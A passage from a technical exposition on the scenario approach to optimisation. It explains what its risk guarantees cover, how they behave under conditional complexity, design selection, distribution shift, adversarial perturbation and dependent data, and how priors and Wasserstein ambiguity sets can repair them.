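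Only some of the examples determine the boundary. Campi and Garatti select all the examples that violate the margin, plus the smallest group of examples exactly on its edge that is needed to reproduce the boundary. This selection has the preference property, so whatever the distribution, ε(k) bounds the probability of misclassifying a new example.

Suppose a hard-margin machine separates 1000 examples, each described by 100 numbers, and 21 examples determine the boundary. At β = 10^-6, the scenario bound is 5.7%. Flat boundaries in 100 dimensions have a VC dimension of 101, and the VC formula gives an uninformative bound above 100%.

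Rocchetta and colleagues ran randomised experiments on 13 real data sets with both versions of the support vector machine, and included older compression bounds. They conclude that the scenario bounds were often tighter when the classes were separable, especially when the true error was small. The scenario bounds were always below 100% and followed the true risk better as the machine's settings changed. The experiments covered only support vector machines, which have a natural selected list. For a neural network, the user would first have to create one, for instance with Pick-to-Learn.

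## What the guarantee says and what it leaves out

Robust optimisation, support vector machines and Pick-to-Learn all lead to a statement of the same form: with confidence 1 − β, the risk is at most ε(s*_N). People can easily read more into it than the theorems support.

### A million customers and one customer

Suppose the largest of 1000 recorded demands is 870 crates. A distribution under which demand exceeds 870 on half of all days could still have produced this record. As Garatti and Campi point out, the theorem does not exclude such a distribution. It does limit how often one would produce a misleading record. Under this distribution, demand would stay at or below 870 on all 1000 days with probability 0.5^1000.

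Garatti and Campi, in *Data-Driven Optimization via the Scenario Approach*, contrast a seller of designs with a buyer. A seller of a million designs with β = 10^-6 can expect at most about one false bound. A buyer whose design has complexity 3 may want to know how often the bound is false among designs with complexity 3, and β doesn't give that rate.

The depot whose site already has room for 1000 crates shows why. The planner extends the building only if a recorded day needed more, so the complexity is 0 when no day did. The risk is then q, the share of all days on which demand exceeds 1000 crates. If q is 50%, the bound ε(0), which is 1.6% at β = 10^-6, is false for every record with complexity 0. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because whenever q is above ε(0), a record of 1000 days has complexity 0 with probability below one in ten million. But q could be anything, so no bound below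 100% on the risk given complexity 0 holds for all distributions.

In general, the probability that the complexity is k and the bound is false is at most β. Dividing by the probability of complexity k gives

P^N{V(z_N) > ε(k) given s*_N = k} ≤ β / P^N{s*_N = k}.

If one record in a hundred has complexity k, then at β = 10^-6 the bound is false for at most one in 10,000 of those records. However, the user doesn't know how common complexity k is.

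### Two depots with independent demand

A complexity can be misleading even if it occurs often enough for the bound to be safe. Calafiore considers a problem with two independent demands, such as a firm setting the capacity of each of two depots to the largest demand recorded there. The complexity is 1 if the same day was the busiest at both depots, which has probability 1/N, and 2 otherwise. The risk is the probability that demand on a new day exceeds at least one of the capacities.

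The risk has the same distribution in both cases, because which day was busiest is independent of how high the demand was on that day. For N = 1000 the average risk is

1 − (1000/1001)²,

or about 0.2%, whether the complexity is 1 or 2. The beta law for a problem whose complexity is always 1 would give 0.1%. Under that law the risk exceeds 1.4% for one record in a million. Among the two-depot records with complexity 1, it does so for about 15 in a million. The a posteriori bound ε(1), which is 2.0%, fails for fewer than one in ten million of them, so here it is safe even for the buyer.

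Garatti and Campi (2021), in *On the consistency of the risk evaluation in the scenario approach*, derive intervals for the risk that are centred on the complexity divided by N. For a two-depot record with complexity 1, the centre would be 0.1%, half the average risk of two-depot records with that complexity.

### The exact law when the complexity varies

Calafiore's law holds for any consistent map that always has exactly one support list. Let p_n(k) be the probability that n scenarios give complexity k. Calafiore calls these probabilities, for all n, the complexity profile. The proof uses M hypothetical fresh scenarios, as in the fixed-complexity case, but is restricted to records with complexity k.

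The first N scenarios have complexity k, and all M fresh ones confirm the decision, exactly when the list of N + M scenarios has complexity k and its support list lies within the first N places. The long list has complexity k with probability p_{N+M}(k), and its support list then lies in the first N places with probability C(N, k)/C(N + M, k). Multiplying the two and dividing by p_N(k) gives

E[(1 − V(z_N))^M given s*_N = k] = [p_{N+M}(k) / p_N(k)] · C(N, k) / C(N + M, k).

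The last fraction is the beta law, and the ratio in square brackets corrects it. With M = 1, the average risk at complexity k is

1 − [p_{N+1}(k) / p_N(k)] · (N + 1 − k)/(N + 1).

If the probability of complexity k does not depend on the number of scenarios, the ratio is 1 and the average risk is k/(N + 1). In the two-depot example, the probability of complexity 1 with n scenarios is 1/n, so the ratio is 1000/1001 and the average risk is 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

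The correction can be upward or downward. Suppose a planner with 20 recorded days accepts a new day only if some recorded day had at least as much demand at both depots. This rule depends only on the recorded days whose demand no other recorded day equalled or exceeded at both depots. Calafiore gives these figures for independent demands.

| Complexity | Average risk | Beta law, k/(N + 1) |
|---|---|---|
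| 1 | 9.3% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 15.7% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 21.5% | 23.8% |
| 9 | 31.5% | 42.9% |

As the record grows, low complexities become rarer and high complexities become more common. The beta law therefore understates the risk for records with low complexity and overstates it for records with high complexity.

### Why the complexity alone is not enough

For any N, any k of at least 1 and any risk level below 100%, Calafiore also constructs a rule that sometimes has complexity k and, whenever it does, has risk above that level. So no bound below 100% on the risk given complexity k can hold for all such rules.

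But his rule does not meet the consistency conditions. Its decision encodes the k smallest numbers in the record, so a new number smaller than these changes the decision even when the decision was appropriate for it. The result therefore does not answer the question for consistent maps.

Garatti and Campi (2023), in *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization*, had already given a convex example with two variables that does meet the conditions. Each scenario is a V-shaped or U-shaped constraint, and the decision is the lowest point that satisfies all of them. The tips of the Vs lie on one horizontal line, above all the Us. Two or more Vs give complexity 2. The complexity is 1 only if the sample contains at most one V, and the decision then violates almost every new V. If 90% of constraints are Vs and N = 20, complexity 1 has a probability of about 2 × 10^-18, but when it occurs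 the risk is at least 90%.

### What a user can add

Garatti and Campi's remedy is a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the user believes before seeing the data. Their result requires a prior only for p, the unknown probability that N scenarios give complexity k. A prior over all possible distributions P would be very hard to write down.

Let b be the largest probability, over all distributions, that the complexity is k and the risk exceeds ε. For any one distribution this combined event has a probability of at most p and at most b. Averaging over the prior gives

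probability that the risk exceeds ε, given complexity k ≤ E[min(p, b)] / E[p].

For large N, b falls steeply as ε rises, so the choice of prior usually matters little. Garatti and Campi take 2500 scenarios, a complexity of 10 and a flat prior, which treats every distribution of the complexity as equally plausible. With 10 variables, the risk exceeds 1% with probability at most 0.23%. With 1000 variables, each complexity has a prior probability of only 1/1001, and the bound on the probability that the risk exceeds 1% is 94%, too high to be useful. But the probability that the risk exceeds 1.5% is at most 0.14%, so having a hundred times as many variables raises the risk bound by only half a percentage point.

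A prior fails when it makes the observed complexity almost impossible. In the example with Vs and Us, suppose a user gives a probability of only one in ten million that all constraints are Us. After seeing complexity 1, this user gets almost the same bound as someone who was sure from the start that all constraints are Us. A user who was certain that 90% are Vs gets no bound below 90%.

One test used 68,040 images, each described by 25 numbers. The smallest box around 500 random images had complexity 13. With a flat prior, it was nearly certain that fewer than 7% of new images would fall outside the box. In 10,000 repetitions of the test, the risks measured in the runs with complexity 13 agreed with this.

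The knowledge can also come from similar problems solved before. Berger and Jungers, for example, learn the complexity from repeated designs. Calafiore lists three ways to obtain the profile: an exact formula, structural limits on it, and simulation. Simulation estimates the probabilities of rare complexities poorly. With 100,000 simulated records, his error margin for two of the probabilities is about 0.5 percentage points at 99% confidence, which is five times the 0.1% probability of complexity 1 for the two depots.

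### Choosing the best of several designs

Suppose a firm has 100 possible sites with the same unknown distribution of demand, and each site has its own 1000 days of records. The firm uses the largest-demand rule to set a capacity for each site, then picks the site with the lowest capacity. Since the distribution is the same everywhere, that site has the highest risk. The risk at any given site exceeds 1.4% with probability 10^-6, but for the chosen site this probability is almost 10^-4.

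As with the 22 candidate slopes, the remedy is to use β/L for each of L designs, which here raises the bound from 1.4% to 1.8%. A small β requires little extra data, and *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) notes that users commonly set it as low as 10^-12. The next table gives the a posteriori bound for N = 1000 and a total β of 10^-6.

| Designs to choose from | Bound at complexity 6 | Bound at complexity 50 |
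|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 9.8% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 10.2% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 10.6% |
| 1,000 | 3.9% | 11.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.7% | 12.1% |

L must count every design the user might have tried, not only those they ran. A user who adjusts a penalty ρ after seeing each result is choosing from the whole grid of possible values. If the grid has a million values, the last row applies, even if they tried only five.

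In the production-planning problem with 22 penalties, Garatti and Campi picked a design with 50% more output than the robust one. The interval for the risk of running out of resources rose from 0–1.4% to 0.9–4.7%. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same correction when bounding how well a trained policy performs on new tasks. The user may decide how many of the n sampled tasks to retain after seeing the results, because the method divides the allowed error probability by n + 1 to cover every possible choice of that number.

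### How bad the failures are

The risk counts a shortage of one crate and a shortage of a thousand crates as one failure each. Suppose an insurer sets its reserve at the largest of 1000 daily claim totals, and one day in 100,000 brings a disaster that costs 100,000 times the reserve. There is a 99% chance that the 1000 days include no disaster. The risk may well be 0.1%, yet disasters cost the insurer an average of one reserve per day.

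Without some limit on the size of losses, 1000 observations cannot bound the average loss for every distribution. With such a limit, the risk bound also bounds the average loss. For example, if demand can never exceed the depot's capacity by more than 200 crates, a risk of at most 1.4% means an average shortage of less than three crates a day.

Certification after the design can instead bound how often failures exceed any given size, such as how often the depot will be short by more than 100 crates. Repeating this for many thresholds bounds the distribution of the cost, but not its extreme end. At N = 1000 and β = 10^-6 for each threshold, no bound on the risk is below ε(0), so the staircase that bounds the cumulative distribution from below never rises above 98.4%. Garatti and Campi's earlier staircase for relaxed problems uses only thresholds at or below the one in the requirement, so it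 shows how much room to spare there is on good days but not how large failures are.

Minimising CVaR makes the decision depend on the size of the recorded losses, but the guarantee still concerns how often a new loss exceeds a threshold. Users who need a guarantee on the expected loss can use distributionally robust optimisation, if Δ is simple enough.

### How far the decision is from the best one

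A depot with room for a million crates has almost no risk but is a terrible design. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* compares two schedules for a set of power generators, one close to optimal and one that keeps every generator on. With the same scenarios, keeping every generator on always had a lower risk of violating a constraint and a higher cost. Larger differences in cost tended to go with larger reductions in risk.

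Even the cheapest decision that fits every scenario can be far more cautious than the user needs. If demand is normal with mean 500 and standard deviation 100, a planner who knew this and accepted a risk of 1.4% would build for about 720 crates. A planner who doesn't know the distribution and builds for the largest of 1000 sampled demands would typically build for about 825, and so pay for 105 extra crates. Dropping or relaxing scenarios lowers the cost, and the two-sided theorem can reveal excessive caution, but neither shows how much cheaper the best decision with the same risk would be.

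### Using a decision once or many times

The risk is the long-run share of new cases in which one fixed decision fails, as long as the cases remain independent draws from P. A depot with a risk of 1.4% will be too small on about 50 days in ten years. But 1.4% is an upper bound, and the average risk is 0.1%, so the planner can expect about four such days.

For a shorter period, the user may want the probability of no failure at all. When the complexity is always 1, the formula for M fresh scenarios gives N/(N + M), so a capacity based on 1000 days will be enough on all of the next 100 days with probability 1000/1100, or 91%. Someone who knew only that the risk was at most 1.4% could guarantee a probability of no more than 25%.

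Now suppose the planner rents space for a single day, so there is no long-run share of days on which the capacity falls short. The relevant figure is the probability of failure over both the record and the new day, which is the average risk of 1/1001. If the planner has only the bound, this probability is at most ε + β, because the record is misleading with probability at most β and otherwise the new day fails with probability at most ε. A company that makes 1000 unrelated one-time decisions, each with a bound of 1.4% fixed in advance, can therefore expect at most about 14 of them to fail. Both figures describe the rule before anyone has seen the data, so a planner who wants the probability of failure given their particular record is in the same position as the buyer.

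Repeated use also lets the planner check the guarantee. Suppose the bound is 1.4%, but the depot is too small on 40 of its first 1000 days. If the bound were true, 40 or more failures would have a probability below one in ten million, and the bound is false for only one record in a million. The likelier explanation is that the new days don't follow the distribution that produced the record.

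## When scenarios are not independent draws from the deployment distribution

The i.i.d. assumption in the scenario approach means that the scenarios are independent of one another and come from the same distribution as the cases where the decision will be applied. A planner whose depot runs short far more often than the bound allows needs to know which of these conditions has failed, because the repairs differ.

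### What each step of the proofs needs

A decision that always has one support list of length d has an average risk of d/(N + 1) as long as the record and the next case are exchangeable.

The bounds that hold with confidence 1 − β also need independence, because their proofs multiply the probabilities that further scenarios confirm the decision.

Suppose an auditor picks 1000 of a firm's 1001 invoices at random and sets a limit equal to the largest. By exchangeability, the remaining invoice exceeds the limit with probability 1/1001. But once the auditor has picked the 1000 invoices, the remaining one is fixed, so the risk is either 0 or 100%. It is 100% in about one audit in a thousand, whereas with independent draws the risk would exceed the 1.4% bound in only about one in a million.

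The risk is also the failure rate in use only if the deployment distribution, written P' from here on, equals P.

### When conditions change

*Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* studies electricity storage made up of the batteries of parked electric vehicles.

 

In this 2025 study, the operator has data on the losses that departing vehicles cause, but drivers may behave differently later. If the later distribution P' can be anything, no guarantee is possible, since P' could put all its probability on departures that the design cannot absorb. The user therefore has to assume some limit on the change.

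The simplest limit uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose the total variation distance between P and P' is at most τ. For a decision z, let F be the set of cases for which z is not appropriate. F is an event, so

P'(F) ≤ P(F) + τ.

The left side is the risk in use, and P(F) is V(z). The inequality holds for every z at once, including the one computed from the data. So whenever the original bound holds, the risk in use is at most ε(s*_N) + τ, and the confidence is still 1 − β. With 1000 scenarios and a complexity of 6, the original bound was 3.1% at β = 10^-6. If τ is 2%, the bound on the risk in use is 5.1%.

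In general nobody can improve on this, because the change may turn 2% of all days from harmless days into days of shortage. The user must also get τ from outside the record, for example from knowing that a new customer will order on at most 2% of days.

Sometimes only the mix of cases changes. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies AI systems that answer a request only when they are confident enough. In one data set, 6.25% of the requests in the evaluation pool were outside the system's scope, against 18.18% in the official test mixture. If nothing else differs, τ is at most 11.9%, which would raise a bound of 3.1% to 15.0%. Someone who knows the new proportions can do better by reweighting the data. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30%, the share of correct answers fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting restored it to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

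### When the record is a selection

A record can also be misleading from the start. Suppose the old depot could handle at most 800 crates a day and turned other orders away, so the record shows sales rather than demand. The largest recorded figure is 800, and the 1.4% bound holds for sales, but demand may exceed 800 crates on a fifth of all days.

If the user knows how much is missing, a slightly sharper form of the total-variation argument applies. Suppose the record omits the 5% of days on which the computer system was down. In the worst case the depot fails on all of them, so the risk over all days is at most 0.95 × 1.4% + 5%, or about 6.3%.

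The user may instead apply the decision to only some of the cases in the record. If the planner will use the depot only on rainy days, which make up a quarter of all days, any event is at most four times as likely on those days as on all days. The risk is then at most four times 1.4%, or just under 6%.

### Opponents and small movements

Total variation can exaggerate a harmless change. If demand always came in whole crates and is now half a crate higher every day, no old value can occur again, so τ is 100%. A limit on how far cases move is more useful here.

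Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, assign each scenario a region containing the cases an opponent could turn it into. The adversarial risk of a decision is the probability that the region for a new scenario contains a case for which the decision is not appropriate. The opponent may see the decision before choosing a case.

Suppose a rival can add up to 79 crates of fake orders to any day's demand, and the depot has room for 870. The depot can fail only when genuine demand is above 791, so the calculation is the same as for 10% of spare room. If six recorded days were above 791, the adversarial risk is at most 3.1%.

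For relaxed convex problems, Campi and colleagues define an adversarial complexity as the number of scenarios whose regions contain a failure, plus the number that lie exactly on the boundary of the design. The earlier functions of N, k and β then give an upper bound on the adversarial risk. They also give a lower bound if the design guards only against cases inside the regions.

With 500 points and β = 10^-4, an ordinary fitted band had a complexity of 7 and a risk of at most 5.5%. But its adversarial complexity was 24, which puts its adversarial risk between 1.6% and 11%. Requiring the band to contain five points from each region (the centre and four on the edge) made it 13% wider and lowered the upper bound on its adversarial risk to 5.5%.

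The same idea applies when the distribution changes. The Wasserstein distance between P and P' is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. The distance is one crate if every day's demand rises by one crate, and also if demand rises by 1000 crates on one day in 1000.

Suppose the distance is at most μ, and pair each old case with a new one so that the average distance within pairs is μ. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction μ/R of the pairs are more than R apart. If a decision fails for a new case, either its partner is more than R away, or the region of radius R around the partner contains a failure. Therefore

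risk in use ≤ (adversarial risk with radius R) + μ/R.

For the depot with R = 79 and μ = 1 crate, this gives 3.1% + 1.3% = 4.4%. A larger R reduces the last term but raises the adversarial risk. The user can try h values of R and choose the best, but β then becomes hβ.

Campi and colleagues measured how loose this bound is for the convex hull of random points in a disc of radius 1. They changed the distribution in two damaging ways, both within the allowed distance μ. One change moved probability from near the rim of the disc to the rim itself, and the other moved it from just inside the hull to just outside.

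| Points | μ | Bound on the risk in use | Risk after moving to the rim | Risk after moving just outside the hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.001 | 20.9% | 7.2% | 11.8% |
| 2000 | 0.0001 | 6.6% | 2.6% | 3.7% |

The change near the hull depends on the finished decision, which the theorem allows. The bound is within a factor of two of that risk, although it must hold for every P and every P' within the distance.

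For a decision that is a single threshold, *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) gives another bound. The probability of exceeding any threshold changes by at most √(2Lμ), where L is an upper bound on the density of the original quantity. For normal demand with a standard deviation of 100 crates and μ = 1, the bound is 8.9 percentage points. It is much looser than the 1.3 points above because L is the density at the peak, while the capacity lies in the tail. The bound also requires knowledge of P.

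### Gradual drift

When conditions drift during collection, the scenarios come from different distributions. *Data-Driven Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs in Nonstationary Environments* (Yan, Parise and Bitar, 2022) assumes that the observations are independent and that distributions k steps apart differ by a Wasserstein distance of at most ρ(k), a known function. To get a guarantee for the next case, the user requires the decision to work for every case within a radius of each scenario, with larger radii for older scenarios if necessary.

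Suppose the distribution of the depot's demand drifts by at most 0.01 crates a day, so ρ(k) = 0.01k. The planner adds a margin of 0.5k crates to the demand recorded k days ago, and builds for the largest total. By Markov's inequality, the drift exceeds that margin with probability at most 0.01k/0.5k, or 2%. Let L be the level that tomorrow's demand exceeds with probability 5%. Each recorded day's total reaches L with probability at least 5% − 2% = 3%. The chance that none of the N totals does is at most 0.97^N, which falls below 10^-6 after 454 days, compared with 270 days without drift.

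The oldest day needs a margin of 227 crates, so a demand of 700 on that day would require a capacity of 927. Even with drift this slow, old data soon requires large margins.

### Observations that depend on each other

Suppose demand stays the same for five days at a time, then takes a new independent value. A thousand recorded days contain only 200 independent draws. The planner's bound of 1.4% is false with probability 0.986^200, or about 6%, instead of one in a million. With N = 200, the correct bound at the one-in-a-million level is 6.7%.

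In such a case, even a correct bound on the long-run risk is a poor guide to tomorrow's risk. If shortages come in runs of five days, a day with a shortage is followed by another four times out of five. Lauer (2023), in *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences*, distinguishes this long-run risk, averaged over all possible histories, from the risk given the latest observations. He also notes that the scenario results he reviews all assume independent sampling.

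Repeated values also make a problem degenerate. Campi and colleagues' proof for relaxed convex problems rules out degeneracy because an independent scenario has zero probability of falling exactly on a boundary that the others determine, but a copy of an earlier scenario can easily do so.

One remedy is to use only scenarios that are far apart in time. If the joint distribution of the selected scenarios is within total-variation distance η of the distribution for independent draws, the probability of a false bound is at most β + η.

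Suppose demand from a days ahead onwards is within 0.5^a, in total variation, of being independent of all demand up to today. The planner keeps every 17th day, which leaves 59 of the 1000. Each kept day after the first adds at most 0.5^17 to η, so η is about 0.0004. With β = 0.0005, the risk is at most 12.1%, with a total chance of error below 10^-3. The bound for 1000 independent days was 0.69%. The planner can still build for the largest of all 1000 demands, since that capacity is at least as high as the largest demand on the 59 kept days. For most other decisions, the user must design from the 59 days alone.

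The mixing time of a process measures how long its dependence on its starting point lasts. *Generalization for slowly mixing processes* explains that dependence usually multiplies the required number of observations by the mixing time, which users rarely know in advance. *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path* (2015) gives a way to estimate it from the data, but only for reversible Markov chains. In such a chain, the next state depends on the past only through the present one, and the chain behaves the same forwards and backwards in time.

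Other work replaces independence with conditions on the process that generates the samples. *Sample Average Approximation for Stochastic Optimization with Dependent Data* (2021) lets the samples come from a process that converges to a fixed distribution. *Rademacher learning rates for iterated random functions* (2025) covers Markov chains in which each step tends to bring different starting points closer together. These results concern average losses or whole classes of models, so they do not show how to infer a decision's risk from its complexity.

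### Whole histories as single scenarios

When the data consist of separate runs, the user can avoid modelling the dependence within a run by treating each run as one scenario. Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, use complete trajectories as scenarios to look for a sequence of sets that will contain the state of an unknown system at every step. The trajectories must be independent, but the states within each one may depend on one another in any way. The risk is the probability that a new trajectory falls outside the set for at least one step. Pantazis and Chong also allow trajectories to shift by a bounded amount, using the theory of Campi and colleagues.

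The depot planner could treat each of 142 full weeks as a scenario and call a capacity appropriate for a week if it is enough on all seven days. If the weeks are independent, then with confidence 1 − 10^-6 the probability of a shortage in a new week is at most 9.3%.

The choice of what counts as a scenario determines what the guarantee covers. Campi and colleagues fitted a band to flight data from a small remotely piloted NASA aircraft, using 1350 measurements picked at random from the 36,006 made on twelve flights. The bound on the risk was 3.17% at β = 10^-4. The band missed 1.36% of other measurements from the same flights and 1.92% of those from four new flights. The theory applies to further measurements from the twelve flights because the 1350 were picked at random, but it does not cover new flights, whose measurements are not random draws from that pool. If each flight were a scenario,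 N would be 12, and even a rule that always has complexity 1 would have a bound of 54% at the same β.

To account for differences between flights, they used adversarial regions, whose size they took from studies of how much measurements vary from flight to flight. This raised the upper bound to 12.0%. A band designed with these regions in mind was 18% wider and had a bound of 2.93%.

### Decisions that change what they meet

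A rival who can order any amount and learns that the depot holds 870 crates can order more than that every day. Past demand is then irrelevant, because the rival's orders depend on the capacity. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) states that when an intelligent adversary observes one's actions, the probability of an event must be conditioned on those actions.

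The same thing can happen without hostility, for example if a larger depot attracts more customers. *Constrained Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization with State-dependent Markov Data* (2022) studies an optimisation method for problems in which the decision controls how the data evolve. The scenario approach can handle such a response if the user knows it. Suppose the present depot holds 600 crates, and every 100 crates of extra capacity attract 20 crates of extra daily demand. The planner can call a capacity z appropriate for an old demand D if

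z ≥ D + 0.2(z − 600).

For D = 870 this requires z to be at least 937.5. The smallest capacity that is appropriate for every recorded day is again a robust scenario solution, with a bound of 1.4%. The planner now accounts for the response in the requirement instead of in P.

If the response is unknown but limited, the earlier repairs still apply. The total-variation and Wasserstein inequalities hold for every decision at once, so P' may depend on the decision as long as it stays within the stated distance of P.

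### Guarding against a set of distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation, which guards against a set of plausible distributions called the ambiguity set, can also handle a change of distribution. If the ambiguity set contains the deployment distribution, any guarantee that holds for every distribution in the set also holds in deployment.

A common choice is a Wasserstein ball around the record, which contains every distribution within Wasserstein distance r of the one that gives each of the N recorded scenarios probability 1/N. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) interprets r as a transport budget that must cover both sampling error and any shift between training and use.

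Because the ambiguity set works with any measure of risk, it also gives bounds on expected cost. For the depot, moving a day's demand by one crate changes that day's shortage by at most one crate, so the average shortage under any distribution in the ball is at most the recorded average plus r. If capacity equals the largest recorded demand, the recorded average shortage is zero. With r = 5, the average shortage is then at most five crates a day, provided the ball contains P'.

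The guarantee depends on r being large enough. Even with no shift, a record of 1000 independent, normally distributed demands with a standard deviation of 100 is on average about four crates away from P. For scenarios made of L > 2 numbers, this distance typically shrinks only like N^(−1/L). When L = 10, halving the distance takes about a thousand times as much data. If the user replaces the record with a fitted model, *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) shows that r must cover the model's approximation error, estimation error and the error from turning it into a finite list of scenarios.

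Computation is also harder. In *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, Hota, Cherukuri and Lygeros (2018) require a limit on the probability of failure to hold for every distribution in the ball. When the constraints are linear in both the decision and the uncertain element, they use a conservative approximation to obtain a tractable convex problem. Garatti and Campi point out that simpler sets, which only bound means and variances, are easier to compute with but in general do not converge to P as data accumulate.

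The Wasserstein version of the scenario bound avoids some of these difficulties. It accounts for sampling error through the complexity, so μ has to cover only the shift. The user does not have to optimise over distributions, but still needs a credible value for μ and a meaningful distance between scenarios, even when they are as complex as electrocardiograms.

### Can the data show that the assumption fails?

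A planner can detect some failures of the i.i.d. assumption from the data. If the recorded days are exchangeable, every ordering is equally likely, so the planner can compare the actual order with shuffled ones. For example, the five busiest of 1000 days would all fall within the last 100 with probability about nine in a million. A planner who chose this test beforehand and saw that result should conclude that demand is rising. Similar tests can detect runs of busy days.

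No test can confirm that the scenarios are i.i.d. draws from the deployment distribution. If fuel was cheap throughout all 1000 days, the days can appear to be in random order and still misrepresent the years ahead. The record also cannot show a change that begins after it ends.

Monitoring during use can detect such a change, but slowly. If the failure rate rises from 3.1% to 5.1%, a planner who accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm needs roughly 1200 days to have a 90% chance of noticing. In *Available Guardrails*, monitoring with 2000 probes detected only 11.3% of a 2.5% shift in the relation between requests and correct outcomes. The requests look the same as before, so such a shift is hard to detect and reweighting the requests does not help.

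With fresh cases from the deployment distribution P', there is no need to compare P' with the old distribution. The earlier formula for held-out tests then bounds the risk in deployment, however the old data arose. The fresh cases must be independent draws from P', and conditions must not change again.
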